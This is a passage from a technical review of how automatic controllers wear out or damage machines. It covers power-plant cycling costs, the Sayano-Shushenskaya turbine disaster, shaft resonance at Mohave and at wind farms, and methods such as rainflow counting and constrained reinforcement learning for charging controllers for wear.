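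Few of the studies in the review calculate how long a turbine will last. Gauges are expensive to fit to a rotating runner and often fail there, and simulations tend to underestimate most of the strains. Some teams now estimate blade strain from sensors on the shaft, which are easier to install, but the estimates become unreliable when the flow is irregular. The Swedish report *Synthesis of research to enable lifetime assessment of hydropower units* (Energiforsk, 2025) still treats a robust method for assessing a unit's lifetime as a goal for future research.

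### What a start costs a coal or gas plant

*Power Plant Cycling Costs* (Kumar, Besuner and colleagues, 2012), a report for NREL, estimates the cost of wear on coal and gas plants from studies of several hundred generating units. The table gives its median estimates in 2011 dollars per megawatt of capacity. They cover maintenance and replacement parts but not start-up fuel. The last column shows the cost of one significant swing in output while the plant keeps running.

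| Plant type | Hot start | Warm start | Cold start | One load swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small coal | 94 | 157 | 147 | 3.34 |
| Large coal | 59 | 65 | 105 | 2.45 |
| Large coal, very high steam pressure | 54 | 64 | 104 | 1.96 |
| Combined gas and steam turbines | 35 | 55 | 79 | 0.64 |
| Large gas turbine | 32 | 126 | 103 | 1.59 |
| Gas turbine derived from a jet engine | 19 | 24 | 32 | 0.63 |
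| Gas-fired boiler and steam turbine | 36 | 58 | 75 | 1.92 |

For a 500 MW coal unit, a hot start costs about $29,500 in wear and a cold start $52,500. A load swing costs about $1,200, but one every day for a year adds up to $447,000, about the same as 15 hot starts. Turbines derived from jet engines are cheap to start because their makers designed them for it.

Kumar and colleagues describe all these figures as lower bounds. The estimates vary widely; for a warm start of a large gas turbine, the middle half range from $26 to $145 per megawatt. Small coal units and large gas turbines appear to cost more to start warm than cold, probably because of the mix of plants in the sample.

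The estimates combine two methods. In the first, a damage model converts each start and load swing into an equivalent number of hot starts, and a regression relates these to the plant's spending. Kumar (2020), in *Update of Reliability and Cost Impacts of Flexible Generation on Fossil-fueled Generators*, says a full analysis needs at least 8 to 10 years of data on costs, hourly output and reliability. The second method builds the estimate from individual parts, using repair orders, temperature readings and interviews with staff.

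The regression cannot fully establish cause and effect, because it starts from the premise, stated by Kumar, that cycling directly causes a significant proportion of a unit's yearly non-fuel costs. The consultancy behind both reports also has a commercial interest in the subject. In Power Magazine, it attributes 60% to 80% of all power-plant failures to cycling, based on its own experience.

Careful operation appears to reduce the damage. Among large coal units, those that cycled most cheaply had a median hot-start cost of $39 per megawatt, compared with $59 for the whole group. Kumar and colleagues suggest that gentler heating, better drains and modified boiler tubes explain the difference. But they selected these units for their low costs, so some may have been lucky or postponed repairs.

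Faster changes in output can also do more harm. In 2012, Kumar and colleagues gave preliminary estimates that ramping a large coal unit at up to twice the usual rate could multiply the cost of a load swing by 1.5 to 10. The 2020 update found no measurable extra cost from ramping 25% faster, but still gave higher expected costs for steam units that doubled their rate.

### Who sets the objective and who pays for the wear

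A governor that responds to every small frequency error may suit the grid operator, who wants a steady frequency, but not the plant's owner, who pays for the bearings and boiler tubes. Whether the owner loses money depends on what the operator pays for.

Yang and colleagues compared simplified versions of three payment schemes, from Sweden, East China and PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. The Swedish version pays for "strength", which is how much a plant's output rises in a standard test when the frequency drops by 0.1 Hz. The PJM version pays for mileage, the total up-and-down movement of the plant's power output. The East China version compares a plant's response with an ideal one.

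In the roughest scenario for a future grid with more wind and solar power, the number of runner-blade movements more than doubled. The strength payment did not change, whereas the mileage payment rose with the movement. Owners under a strength scheme can still include wear in their asking price, but they have to predict that wear.

Suppose a turbine needs a $3 million overhaul every 40 years without frequency control and every 20 years with it. The extra wear costs about $205 a day, so a fixed payment of $400 a day leaves the owner $195 better off. If rougher frequency doubles the cost of the extra wear to $411 a day, the owner loses $11 a day, even though the grid now needs the service more. A payment that doubled with mileage would leave the owner $389 a day better off.

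Mileage is a proxy too, and Yang and colleagues note that it mainly measures the quantity of regulation, not its quality. An owner might therefore profit from a governor that moves more than the grid needs. The strength test can also mislead. In one simulation with fixed runner blades, the turbine became so inefficient during the test that its output fell when it should have risen. This implied a negative payment, even though the turbine had made the grid's frequency steadier over the whole day.

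For coal and gas plants, the conflict is over starts. Suppose shutting down the 500 MW coal unit overnight saves $25,000 in running costs, and restarting it takes $12,000 of fuel. A dispatch program that leaves out wear calculates a saving of $13,000 and schedules the shutdown. With the $29,500 of wear included, the shutdown loses $16,500. Kumar and colleagues list staying online at a small loss as one way to avoid cycling costs. They also warn of a feedback loop, in which a program that underestimates the cost of a start schedules more starts, which wear the unit out faster.

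An owner who knows the true cost can correct the program by bidding it, but the managers of the coal plant that NREL studied did not know it. Using the lower-bound costs, NREL found that extra cycling across the western American grid would reduce the value of added wind and solar power by only 0.1% to 0.7%. Kumar and colleagues object that such totals hide heavy cycling at individual plants, whose owners may bear most of the cost.

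### Why plant records leave the cause uncertain

Kumar describes an older coal plant that has started three to six times a year and used up 40% to 80% of its design life through creep. If it switches to 50 starts a year, parts may fail after two to six years. Because creep from the decades of steady running interacts with fatigue from the new schedule, both may contribute to the failures, and someone reading the repair records could blame either or both.

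Lower maintenance spending can also hide wear, so a schedule judged by repair bills alone may seem to have become gentler. An owner who plans to close a plant may stop replacing parts, so each start appears to cost less while breakdowns increase. Kumar projected slightly cheaper hot and warm starts for ordinary coal units in 2030, partly because owners were spending less. For small coal units, the lower-bound effect of one hot start on the year's forced outage rate (roughly the share of time lost to breakdowns) rose from 0.0086 percentage points in the 2012 report to 0.0194 in the projection. At the projected figure, a hundred hot starts would add almost two percentage points to the rate.

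Larger samples could help separate these causes, but hydropower plants are often one of a kind, and Nobilo and colleagues conclude that there are too few similar units for lifetime statistics. Coal and gas units are more alike, but much of the data is private. Kumar and colleagues published their lower-bound costs, while the consultancy kept the upper bounds and full cost distributions out of the public report, so outsiders cannot check how many plants had costs far above the median.

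A plant with two similar turbines could run a better test by giving one governor a wide dead band and the other a narrow one. Alternating the settings, as the chiller trials alternated controllers, would spread the damage over both turbines. The owner would have to keep the settings fixed for years, maintain both turbines in the same way, and then open them and measure the wear on the bearings.

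## Accidents in which automatic control met an unmodelled limit

On the morning of 17 August 2009, Unit 2 broke loose at Sayano-Shushenskaya, a hydropower plant in southern Siberia. Water burst into the turbine hall and 75 people died. Frequency regulation usually takes decades to wear out a turbine, but Unit 2 had been the lead turbine for regulating the Siberian grid for a single night. During that night, an automatic controller that took no account of vibration had repeatedly sent the turbine through a range of output in which it shook violently. The turbine's vibration had also been rising for months, and the people who ran the plant had not dealt with the cause. The accident was therefore partly a specification failure and partly a failure of maintenance and management.

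### From a fire at Bratsk to a broken turbine

The plant had ten turbines of 640 MW each. *Analytical-numerical analysis of closed-form dynamic model of Sayano-Shushenskaya hydropower plant* (Kuznetsov, Yuldashev and Yuldashev, 2021) describes the four output ranges established by full-scale tests in the 1980s. In range I, at low output, a turbine ran acceptably but inefficiently. In range II it vibrated strongly, and operation there was labelled "not recommended". Range III was the best for operation, and range IV, above it, was forbidden. At the water level on the day of the accident, range II covered about 265 to 570 MW.

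The shaking comes from the water leaving the turbine. At part load, this water can form a thick vortex that swings around the centre of the outlet pipe and makes the pressure pulsate (Fedorov and Petrenya, 2021, *Научные аспекты техногенной аварии и восстановления Саяно-Шушенской ГЭС*). Both men served on the official commissions that dealt with the accident.

The Bratsk plant normally did 80% of the region's regulation and Sayano-Shushenskaya only 20%, according to JEPIC's *ロシア：サヤノ・シュシェンスコエ水力における爆発事故の調査結果を発表* (2009), a Japanese summary of the official findings. The timeline below mainly follows Power Magazine's *Investigating the Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydro Power Plant Disaster*, which was written with access to the turbine's operating logs.

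- **20:31, 16 August.** A fire at Bratsk cut its communication lines to the Siberian dispatch centre. The dispatcher ordered Sayano-Shushenskaya to take over the regulation. Staff there switched the joint load controller, which divides the plant's output among its turbines, into regulating mode.
- **23:14.** Dispatchers started Unit 2, which the plant had been holding in reserve, and put it first in line for load changes.
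- **Overnight.** Unit 2 climbed to about 600 MW, dropped below 250 MW for much of the night, and then swung up and down again.
- **About 08:00, 17 August.** Vibration at the turbine's bearing reached about 600 micrometres, against a limit of 160.
- **08:13.** The joint controller lowered Unit 2 into range II again. Its output was 475 MW and its vibration 840 micrometres when the studs that held down the turbine's cover gave way.

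Water pressure threw the cover, the turbine and the generator's rotor upwards, about 1,700 tonnes in all. The flood shorted out the plant's electrical equipment, and the gates that let water in from the reservoir had no independent emergency power supply, so the control room could not close them. Workers closed them by hand, which took until about 09:30, and water flowed in for more than an hour. The lack of an emergency supply was a fault in the plant's protection, separate from anything the controller had done to Unit 2.

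### What the joint controller lacked

*Reflections on Russian Accident on August 17th 2009* (Kolesnikov, 2009) gives the most detailed list of the controller's faults. It is a set of slides by an insurance engineer, based on the official report and Russian internet sources. According to the slides, the turbines' manufacturer had not approved the controller's method, and the controller had no criteria for choosing the lead turbine or how long to keep it in that role. It also took no account of each turbine's power limits, physical condition or vibration in range II. Munich Re's *Major loss in hydroelectric power plant*, an insurer's account, similarly says that the new control system was "not adapted exactly to the installed turbines".

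The controller could still supply the power that the grid needed, but range II and the turbine's condition were unmodelled limits. A "not recommended" warning in a manual restricts a controller only if someone programs it in as a rule.

Such a rule was feasible. Suppose the six turbines regulating that night had to raise their combined output from 1,800 to 3,000 MW. If the controller divided the load equally, each turbine would go from 300 to 500 MW and stay in range II throughout. If it instead ran three turbines at 600 MW with the others stopped, and later ran five at 600 MW, two turbines would cross range II once each and none would stay there. With that day's limits, six turbines could supply any total up to 3,840 MW without any of them staying in range II, provided that some could run below 265 MW.

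A complete ban on entering range II would not have worked, because a turbine has to cross it to reach full power. Running at low output to avoid the range also does harm. In a talk summarised in Engineering New Zealand's *Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydropower Plant Disaster* (2022), the engineer Don Erpenbeck estimates that efficiency falls to 50–60% at about 200 MW and says that much of the lost energy damages the machine. A sensible controller would therefore need to penalise low output and each crossing, as well as have a rule against staying in the range.

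### How often Unit 2 crossed the range

Fedorov and Petrenya write that Unit 2 passed through range II five times during the night and failed on the sixth pass. Erpenbeck counts four crossings within one hour, two up and two down. The counts may be compatible, because he also describes an earlier climb to 600 MW and a final descent that night.

The totals for longer periods differ as well. Fedorov and Petrenya give 210 crossings under the joint controller, while Kolesnikov gives 232 entries into range II in 2009. Some of the difference could come from crossings under other forms of control, but neither source gives its counting method.

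Crossings of range II alone can't explain why Unit 2 was the turbine that broke. By Kolesnikov's figures, it spent 46 minutes in that range in 2009, or about 12 seconds per visit, so the controller usually moved it through quickly. Unit 4 entered the range 490 times and spent 98 minutes there, more than twice as long, yet its cover held. In the months before the accident, according to Power Magazine, no turbine except Unit 2 had vibration above 200 micrometres.

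Miner's rule can roughly estimate how much the crossings might have contributed. This estimate assumes that Unit 2 ran for 100 days in 2009 and that the load on its studs varied at the same rate inside and outside range II. With the exponent of 3 used earlier for welded steel, the load swings in range II would have had to be about 15 times as large as those outside it to do as much damage in 46 minutes as the others did over the rest of the 100 days. That ratio seems high, but the ordinary swings may at first have been too small to damage sound studs. In that case, the crossings could have started cracks that ordinary vibration later extended. The calculation also leaves out the turbine's previous 29 years of service.

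### What people did

Unit 2 was a poor choice for the lead turbine. Power Magazine reports that dispatchers considered it the most reliable because it had recently been maintained. Between January and March 2009, repair crews had upgraded its speed controls but failed to fix its excessive vibration. According to Kolesnikov, the vibration after the repair was 93% of the limit when it should have been 38%. The plant took Unit 2 out of service in early August because of the vibration, and dispatchers started it again less than two weeks later. Erpenbeck says the reason for the choice is unknown, but suggests that operators trusted the recent refurbishment.

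People had grounds to stop the turbine well before that night. Munich Re estimates that its vibration passed the limit by June, and Power Magazine found in the logs that the vibration stayed above 600 micrometres for a long time. The joint controller was on trial in 2008 but entered regular service only on 21 July 2009, so the turbine was probably over its limit by then.

Accounts differ about the new vibration monitor on Unit 2. Kolesnikov says it was out of service. According to Power Magazine, it was running, but operators were not allowed to rely on its readings because the plant had not formally accepted it. Erpenbeck says that vibration alarms kept going off and operators silenced them. In all three accounts, high vibration did not change the controller's commands or stop the turbine automatically, so someone had to decide to act.

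The cover had 80 studs, each 80 millimetres thick, and investigators examined 49. Forty-one had fatigue cracks, two had broken without fatigue, and six had undamaged threads, which suggests that they had no nuts when the cover lifted. On average, fatigue had cut through about 65% of a stud's cross-section.

It is less certain that somebody left those six nuts off. Power Magazine concludes nobody had installed them, and Munich Re says workers may have forgotten them during the last service. But Fedorov and Petrenya think the nuts may have unscrewed themselves. The design had no locking device, and Erpenbeck notes that large bolts tend to loosen because they lose their tension after only a small turn. Either way, an inspection could have found the missing nuts.

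The authorities mainly blamed people. The official report listed 24 people as responsible, according to JEPIC. Russia's industrial safety regulator accused six senior officials of "negligence, laxity, and a lack of engineering thinking", according to Power Magazine's *Russian Report Finds Hydroelectric Plant Catastrophe Resulted from Negligence, Laxity*. The Investigative Committee of Russia charged seven managers and monitoring staff at the plant with breaking safety rules. In December 2014, a court sentenced the director and the chief engineer to six years in prison and two deputies to more than five years, according to Hamill in *Sayano Shushenskaya 2009 Accident Update*. The monitoring staff's sentences were suspended or amnestied.

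None of those convicted had designed the controller. That doesn't show the controller played no part, because a criminal court decides who broke a duty, while an engineer looks for every change that would have prevented the accident. Stopping Unit 2 in June would have prevented it. A rule barring any turbine with vibration above 160 micrometres from regulating would probably have prevented it too, if the controller had received a trustworthy vibration reading.

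### Disputes about the final trigger

The official report appeared on 3 October 2009, and the regulator withdrew it a few months later, according to Hamill. The report blamed fatigue in the studs. Most engineers accept that the studs were badly fatigued, but they disagree about what finally broke them.

A rough calculation shows why disagreement is possible. Judging by the strength of their steel, 80 sound studs could have held about 20,000 tonnes. If the 31 unexamined studs were like the other 49, the cracks and missing nuts would have reduced this to about 6,000 tonnes. Erpenbeck estimates that the water pushed up on the cover with a force of up to 6,500 tonnes while about 1,800 tonnes of machinery pressed down, which left up to 4,700 tonnes for the studs to hold. The damaged studs might barely have held a steady load shared equally. A strong pulsation or an uneven load could have broken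 the weakest, and the rest would then have failed one after another.

Hamill, a hydropower engineer, doubts that fatigue explains such a violent upward movement, or why Units 7 and 9 suffered similar damage. He suggests that Unit 2 suddenly lost its electrical load and its guide vanes closed too fast. The water below the turbine would have kept moving, leaving a vapour-filled cavity, and then rushed back and struck the turbine from underneath. The vanes could have closed too fast because of a very fast governor setting, perhaps chosen so that the plant could respond quickly to the grid. If he is right, the limit left out of the automatic control was how fast the vanes could safely close, rather than fatigue.

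Some evidence goes against this explanation. Interfax's *Watchdog says broken turbine blade, generator gyration not causes of Sayano-Shushenskaya HPP* (2009) reports that the head of the regulator rejected a hydraulic impact within days of the accident. Geophysicists also found no such impact in recordings from a nearby seismic station. According to Science First Hand's *The Symphony of Catastrophes*, the recordings show small vibrations starting 2.7 seconds before the cover came off, which the geophysicists interpret as the first nuts breaking away. Hamill found no published record of how fast the governor was set to close the vanes, the figure that would best test his idea. Erpenbeck attributes the damage to Units 7 and 9 to short circuits in their generators, but he still thinks a pressure surge, an electrical fault or both could have triggered the failure of Unit 2.

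Kuznetsov and colleagues propose that the control loop itself may have caused vibration. They model the turbine, generator and governor together. In simplified notation, the flow of water Q and the turning force M on the shaft follow

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = \frac{S}{l\rho}\left(p_u - p_l - \frac{Q^2}{C^2\mu^2}\right), \qquad M = \frac{k\,Q^3}{C^2\mu^2\,\omega}$$

where μ is the opening of the guide vanes, ω the turbine's speed, and p_u and p_l the pressures at the top and bottom of the supply pipe. S and l are the pipe's cross-section and length, ρ is the density of water, and C and k are constants.

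These equations show one reason a water turbine is hard to control. Suppose the governor opens the vanes 5% wider to get more power. The water in the pipe takes time to speed up, so for a moment the flow Q stays the same while μ² grows, and the turning force falls by about 9%. Once the flow catches up, the force settles 5% above its original value. A governor that reacts too strongly to the early dip can keep the machine swinging.

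In the simulation, the turbine settled at the normal grid voltage and at 70% of it, but at 89% it went into an oscillation that did not die away. Kuznetsov and colleagues associate this middle region with range II because the turbine settled on either side of it.

The model shows that such an instability is possible, but the link to the accident is weak. It represents a reduction in power by lowering the grid's voltage, whereas the joint controller lowered Unit 2's power by command. The constant k did not come from measurements of the plant's turbines. Different numerical methods also produced very different stability regions, and with one, the system was unstable everywhere. The oscillation is in the generator's speed and angle, and the model does not include bearings or studs. Simpler models of the same plant did not oscillate.

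Other explanations place the cause outside the turbine. *Причины аварии на Саяно-Шушенской ГЭС в августе 2009 г* (2020), for instance, attributes the accident to processes around the dam, including movement of the dam itself. These disputes affect judgments of how much the controller contributed on the morning of the accident, but not the finding that it could command a turbine whose vibration was five times the limit.

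The owner had replaced all ten turbines by the end of 2014. According to Fedorov and Petrenya, the new turbines vibrate much less and have a narrower operating range to avoid, and high vibration now triggers the plant's protection system.

### The shafts at Mohave

Engineers' model of the grid at Mohave, a power station in southern Nevada, left out the long steel shaft that a turbine shares with its generator. The shaft can twist slightly, like a spring with heavy weights along it, and at its natural frequencies even a small repeated push can build up a large twist. Designers of transmission lines had no obvious reason to include the shaft in their calculations, because they were working on electrical equipment many kilometres away.

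Long power lines impede alternating current, an effect called inductive reactance. From about 1950, engineers cancelled part of this reactance by connecting capacitors in series with the lines, which let them carry more power. Farmer and Agrawal write in *Subsynchronous resonance* that by 1971 engineers were cancelling up to 70% of it on some lines, with little concern for side effects.

A capacitor and an inductive line together form a circuit with its own natural frequency,

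$$f_e = f_0\sqrt{\frac{X_C}{X_L}}$$

where f₀ is the grid frequency, 60 hertz in the United States, X_C is the capacitors' reactance and X_L the inductive reactance of the whole circuit, including the generator. A current at frequency f_e pushes on the spinning rotor at the difference, f₀ − f_e. If the capacitors cancel a quarter of the reactance, f_e is 30 hertz and the push also comes 30 times a second. A shaft with a natural frequency near 30 hertz then begins to twist.

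The twisting also makes the rotor speed up and slow down, which generates a small voltage at f_e. This voltage drives more current through the circuit, and that current twists the shaft harder. If this effect adds energy faster than friction and other losses remove it, the twisting grows until something breaks or the circuit changes.

In 1970, a switching operation on the grid left a Mohave generator connected only through a line with series capacitors. The shaft between the generator and its exciter, the machine that supplies current to the rotor, twisted back and forth until it was damaged. Repairs took several months. The same thing happened in 1971, and engineers identified the cause only after this second failure. The damage to the shaft gave no sign that capacitors far down the line were involved, so after the first failure the generator was repaired and returned to service without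 the cause being removed.

Walker, Bowler and colleagues (1975) later tested the station's second turbine. They set off twisting vibrations in the shaft and measured its natural frequencies and how quickly each vibration died away at different loads. They then compared the frequencies with calculated values. Engineers can use such measurements to check whether a planned line will excite a particular shaft. Remedies include using fewer capacitors, filtering out the dangerous frequencies, and fitting relays that bypass the capacitors when an oscillation begins.

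At Mohave, the switching rearranged the grid without regard to a limit that nobody had included in the model. No optimiser was sacrificing the shaft's life. The case is closer to Rohrs and colleagues' unstable adaptive controller than to a heating controller with no penalty for starts, since a penalty for shaft wear would not have helped engineers who didn't know what was causing the wear.

Such omissions can recur even after the mechanism is well known. Sargent & Lundy's *Forensic analysis of gas turbine generator shaft failures* describes a gas-fired plant that began operating near several lines with series capacitors. Nobody had analysed the risk of resonance beforehand, partly because engineers expected gas turbines to be less vulnerable. The plant's generator rotors were later damaged, and Sargent & Lundy investigated resonance as a possible contributor.

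### Converter controls at Square Butte and on wind farms

At Square Butte in North Dakota, a converter turned alternating current from a nearby power station into direct current for a long line to Minnesota. The converter adjusted the power many times a second, and an additional automatic control varied the power to calm slow swings on the surrounding grid. In field tests in 1977, engineers found that this additional control amplified a twisting vibration of the nearby generator's shaft at about 11.5 hertz.

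A short delay can make a controller amplify a motion it was meant to damp. Suppose a controller changes the converter's power when the generator's speed changes, and the response takes 30 milliseconds to arrive. For a slow swing that repeats every two seconds, the delay is about 5 degrees of a cycle, so the correction opposes the swing almost perfectly. For a twist at 11.5 hertz, a cycle lasts 87 milliseconds, so the same delay is about 124 degrees. Because this is more than 90 degrees, the correction pushes with the motion and adds energy to the twist in every cycle.

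At Square Butte, the control worked as its designers intended at the frequencies they had considered, but it also amplified a vibration that could have destroyed a shaft. Engineers discovered the problem before that happened and changed the control to stop the amplification. The case shows the value of testing a new controller together with the machines around it.

Later cases involved wind farms, whose turbines often connect to the grid through fast electronic converters. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes an October 2009 accident in *Sub-Synchronous Interaction between Series-Compensated Transmission Lines and Generation* (2011). A wire failed on a high-voltage line, and protective equipment correctly disconnected the line within about 40 milliseconds. That left two wind farms, with about 300 turbines in total, connected through a single line with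 series capacitors.

Within 200 milliseconds, an oscillation between the capacitors and the turbines' controls grew large enough to damage the turbines. The voltage rose to nearly twice normal before the capacitors were bypassed, 1.5 seconds after the line tripped. The damage was in the wind farms' control circuits, so the cause was electrical overload, not shaft fatigue. NERC attributes the instability to both the converter controls and the generators' electrical properties. Farmer and Agrawal classify what appears to be the same event, at a Texas wind farm in 2009, as an effect of the generators alone. New control software can help only if the controls contribute to the instability.

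In July 2015, oscillations from a wind farm in Xinjiang, in western China, twisted the shaft of a generator 300 kilometres away. Relays that monitored shaft stress disconnected three large thermal generators. Their owners suddenly lost output, but the relays were responding directly to the stress that threatened the machines. The turbine at Sayano-Shushenskaya had no comparable system to shut it down when it vibrated too much.

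### Whether learning controllers have caused such accidents

The controllers in these accidents followed fixed rules or formulas. A learning controller could have failed in the same way at Sayano-Shushenskaya if its designers had rewarded it only for matching the grid's demand and given it no vibration readings. It would not have learned to spare Unit 2 because of the vibration, but it might have learned to favour other turbines if Unit 2 followed commands less accurately.

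The damage by learning controllers described earlier happened in laboratories, where humanoid robots broke their knee gears and a robot arm wore out plastic tools. The published trials on working chillers and heat pumps do not report that the controller wore out or broke a machine.

This is only weak evidence that learning controllers cause little damage to machines. If 30 plants each used one for a year, and each had a 9% risk of a breakdown in that time, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of them broke down. Slow wear would be even less likely to show up, as in the three-month chiller trials.

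The public would also be much more likely to hear about some failures than others. The disaster at Sayano-Shushenskaya killed 75 people and led to a government investigation. A chiller that wears out a few years early results only in a repair bill, and collections of AI incidents that rely on press reports would probably miss it. Even at Mohave, where the damage was sudden and expensive, engineers found the cause only after a second shaft broke.

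The lack of reported breakages doesn't imply hidden damage either, because precautions such as the limit on chiller starts may have worked. Operators could find out whether they did by recording which controller issued each command and keeping that record with the machine's repair history for as long as the machine runs.

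## Ways to write wear into the objective or the constraints

Designers can account for wear by adding a penalty for it to the controller's objective, setting a limit on it, or having the controller aim for a chosen machine lifetime. They can also have the controller infer unstated limits. Each method needs different information and fails differently when that information is poor.

### Charging for wear

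The usual charge for an action is

$$\text{cost of wear} = C\,\Delta D$$

where C is the price of replacing the part and ΔD is the share of its life that the action uses up. If every start does about the same harm, ΔD is one divided by the rated number of starts, as in the heat-pump study. Batteries and fatigued metal are harder to price, because the designer first has to divide their load history into cycles by rainflow counting.

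*Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle Aging Mechanisms in Pay for Performance Settings* (2017) describes the rainflow algorithm, which reduces the battery's charge history to its turning points and checks four consecutive points at a time. If the middle swing is no larger than the swings on either side, the algorithm counts it as a full cycle, deletes its two end points and repeats the check. When no more full cycles can be found, each remaining swing counts as half a cycle.

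Suppose a battery charges from 20% to 70%, drops to 50%, charges to 90% and then discharges to 20%. The drop from 70% to 50% is smaller than the charges before and after it, so it counts as a full cycle of depth 20%. Removing its end points leaves 20%, 90% and 20%, which make two half cycles of depth 70%. With the lithium-ion ageing formula used earlier, this gives about 13% more damage than counting the four swings as separate half cycles, because it treats the two upward movements as parts of one deep charge.

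A learning controller needs a reward at every step, but rainflow counting can't determine a cycle's damage until the cycle closes, which may be hours after the command that deepened it. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward based on completed cycles would be zero at most steps, which makes learning slow and unstable.

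Kwon and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, give the controller the battery's last three turning points as extra inputs. These are enough to tell whether a cycle has just closed. Each step then costs only the damage that it adds to the current swing:

$$h_t = \Phi(|c_{t+1}-c_s|) - \Phi(|c_t-c_s|)$$

Here c is the battery's charge, c_s is the latest turning point that still counts, and Φ(d) is the damage from a swing of depth d. With the earlier lithium-ion formula, discharging from 60% to 50% causes over seven times as much damage when the discharge began at 90% as when it began at 60%.

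Kwon and Zhu tested this charge on a simulated 200 kWh battery that traded electricity and helped to regulate grid frequency. For comparison, another learning controller used a flat charge for each unit of energy moved. The new charge led to a higher total reward than the flat one on 44 of 60 test days, and on 49 when ageing cost twice as much. Most of the gain came from reduced ageing.

However, the charge does not quite match their damage formula, Φ(d) = αe^{1.3d}, which assigns damage of α even to a swing of zero depth. The controller subtracts one value of Φ from another, so this fixed part cancels out. Under the full formula, one swing across the whole capacity does 3.67α of damage, slightly less than the 3.83α from two swings of half the depth. Under the controller's charge, the single deep swing counts as 2.67α and the two shallower ones together as only 1.83α. A small simplification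 in how wear is charged can therefore change which schedule appears less damaging.

Srinivasa and colleagues used a similar penalty as a stand-in for damage when two simulated batteries shared the work of following a frequency signal. They then measured the damage by applying rainflow counting to the complete history. The table shows two of the nine pairs of battery sizes they tested with an artificial signal. A reward closer to zero is better, and the damage is the total for both batteries.

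| Battery sizes | Rule for sharing the work | Reward | Counted damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | In proportion to size | −41.64 | 0.31 |
| 3 and 5 | Best immediate reward | −28.41 | 0.28 |
| 3 and 5 | Learned | −24.57 | 0.35 |
| 10 and 10 | In proportion to size | −50.46 | 0.30 |
| 10 and 10 | Best immediate reward | −47.27 | 0.47 |
| 10 and 10 | Learned | −44.88 | 0.16 |

The learned controller roughly halved the damage to the larger pair. With the smaller pair, it earned the best reward but did the most damage. The rule that maximized immediate reward always earned more reward than the proportional split, but it caused more damage in seven of the nine cases. One likely reason is that the reward and the final damage count used different damage formulas. With a recorded signal from the American grid operator PJM, the learned controller caused less damage than the proportional split for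 every pair of sizes.

### When replacement cost is the wrong price

C may be wrong even if the damage formula is perfect. Kumtepeli, Hesse and colleagues (2024), in *Depreciation Cost is a Poor Proxy for Revenue Lost to Aging*, simulated a grid battery that traded electricity until it had lost 20% of its capacity. Based on replacement cost, the price of wear for a $1,000 battery would be $50 per percentage point of capacity lost. The battery earned most over its life when the price was about six times that, or three times with interest at 5% a year. A badly chosen price could cut profit by 30% to 50%.

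The right price for battery wear depends on what the owner does when the battery wears out. Kumtepeli and colleagues stop counting revenue at that point, so using up 1% of the battery's life loses 1% of its potential lifetime revenue. If that revenue is six times the purchase price, wear should be priced at six times the replacement cost. An owner who replaces the battery immediately loses only 1% of the price of a new one.

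Limiting wear on the British grid battery described earlier can make money for an owner who will not replace it but lose money for one who will. Replacement cost C is therefore a reasonable price to put on the wear of a compressor that its owner would replace at once, as long as C includes the cost of the days without heating.

Kumtepeli and colleagues also tried setting the price automatically, from the average revenue per unit of ageing over the past year. This earned €1,528.9 per kWh of capacity, compared with €1,529.3 for the best fixed price. They warn that the method works only if recent revenue is a good guide to future revenue. That condition was easy to meet in a simulation built on one year of market prices.

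### Capping average wear

A designer who can't put a price on wear may still know how much is acceptable. A constrained Markov decision process keeps a running total of wear separate from the reward and sets a limit on it:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here c_t is the wear at step t, d is the allowance, and 𝔼 means the average over everything that might happen. The usual algorithm turns the limit back into a price, λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. It trains the controller on r − λc, estimates the resulting wear J_c, and adjusts the price:

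$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while wear exceeds the allowance and falls when there is room to spare. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation". With unlimited data, the procedure leads to the best policy that respects the limit, according to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026).

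*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* tests the method on a simulated factory with a carbon budget. A controller trained by ordinary learning earned 258 but exceeded the budget by emitting 99 units of carbon. The controller trained with the multiplier earned 178, emitted 28 units and stayed within the budget at a learned price of 1.40 per unit. Each avoided unit cost the factory an average of 1.12 in lost earnings, which is below the learned price because the last units are the most expensive to avoid.

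The price may never settle if no single schedule meets the limit exactly. In the earlier water-pump example, a second daily start saved $16 and a third saved $12. The controller therefore makes three starts a day at any price below $12, and two at any price between $12 and $16. If the limit is an average of 2.5, the price keeps moving above and below $12, and the controller switches between the two schedules. To meet the limit exactly, it has to mix them, for example by making two starts on half the days and three on the others. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the same reason for letting such controllers choose partly at random. Methods such as the one in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduce the oscillation during training, but that paper's tests were all in simulation.

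A limit on the average also allows heavy use on a few days. An average of four starts a day over a year allows 146 starts on each of ten days and none on the rest. That may be acceptable for fatigue, since Miner's rule adds up damage regardless of when it occurs, but it could destroy a motor whose windings need to cool between starts.

A multiplier shared by several limits also fails to enforce each one separately. The electricity-network controller in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) combines all its operating limits into a single total. A controller trained this way could exceed one limit by more and another by less while the total stayed the same. If the limits protect different machines, each limit needs its own multiplier.

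Liebeskind and colleagues limited discomfort rather than wear, and set an allowance of zero, which was impossible to meet because some simulated periods began with the house already outside its comfort range. The multiplier could therefore only rise, and it reached its cap of 100 in all ten training runs. The limit then acted as a fixed penalty weight of 100, and the two learning controllers still left an average of 7.5 and 12.7 kelvin-hours of discomfort a fortnight. An allowance of zero wear would fail in the same way, since every start uses up some of the equipment's life.

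### Limits that hold at every step

One way to protect a motor from short periods of damaging operation is to learn a separate multiplier, or penalty weight, for each situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a neural network to set these multipliers. According to the paper, such a network can set them too high in safe situations that resemble dangerous ones, and it makes the oscillation worse unless the training method corrects for it.

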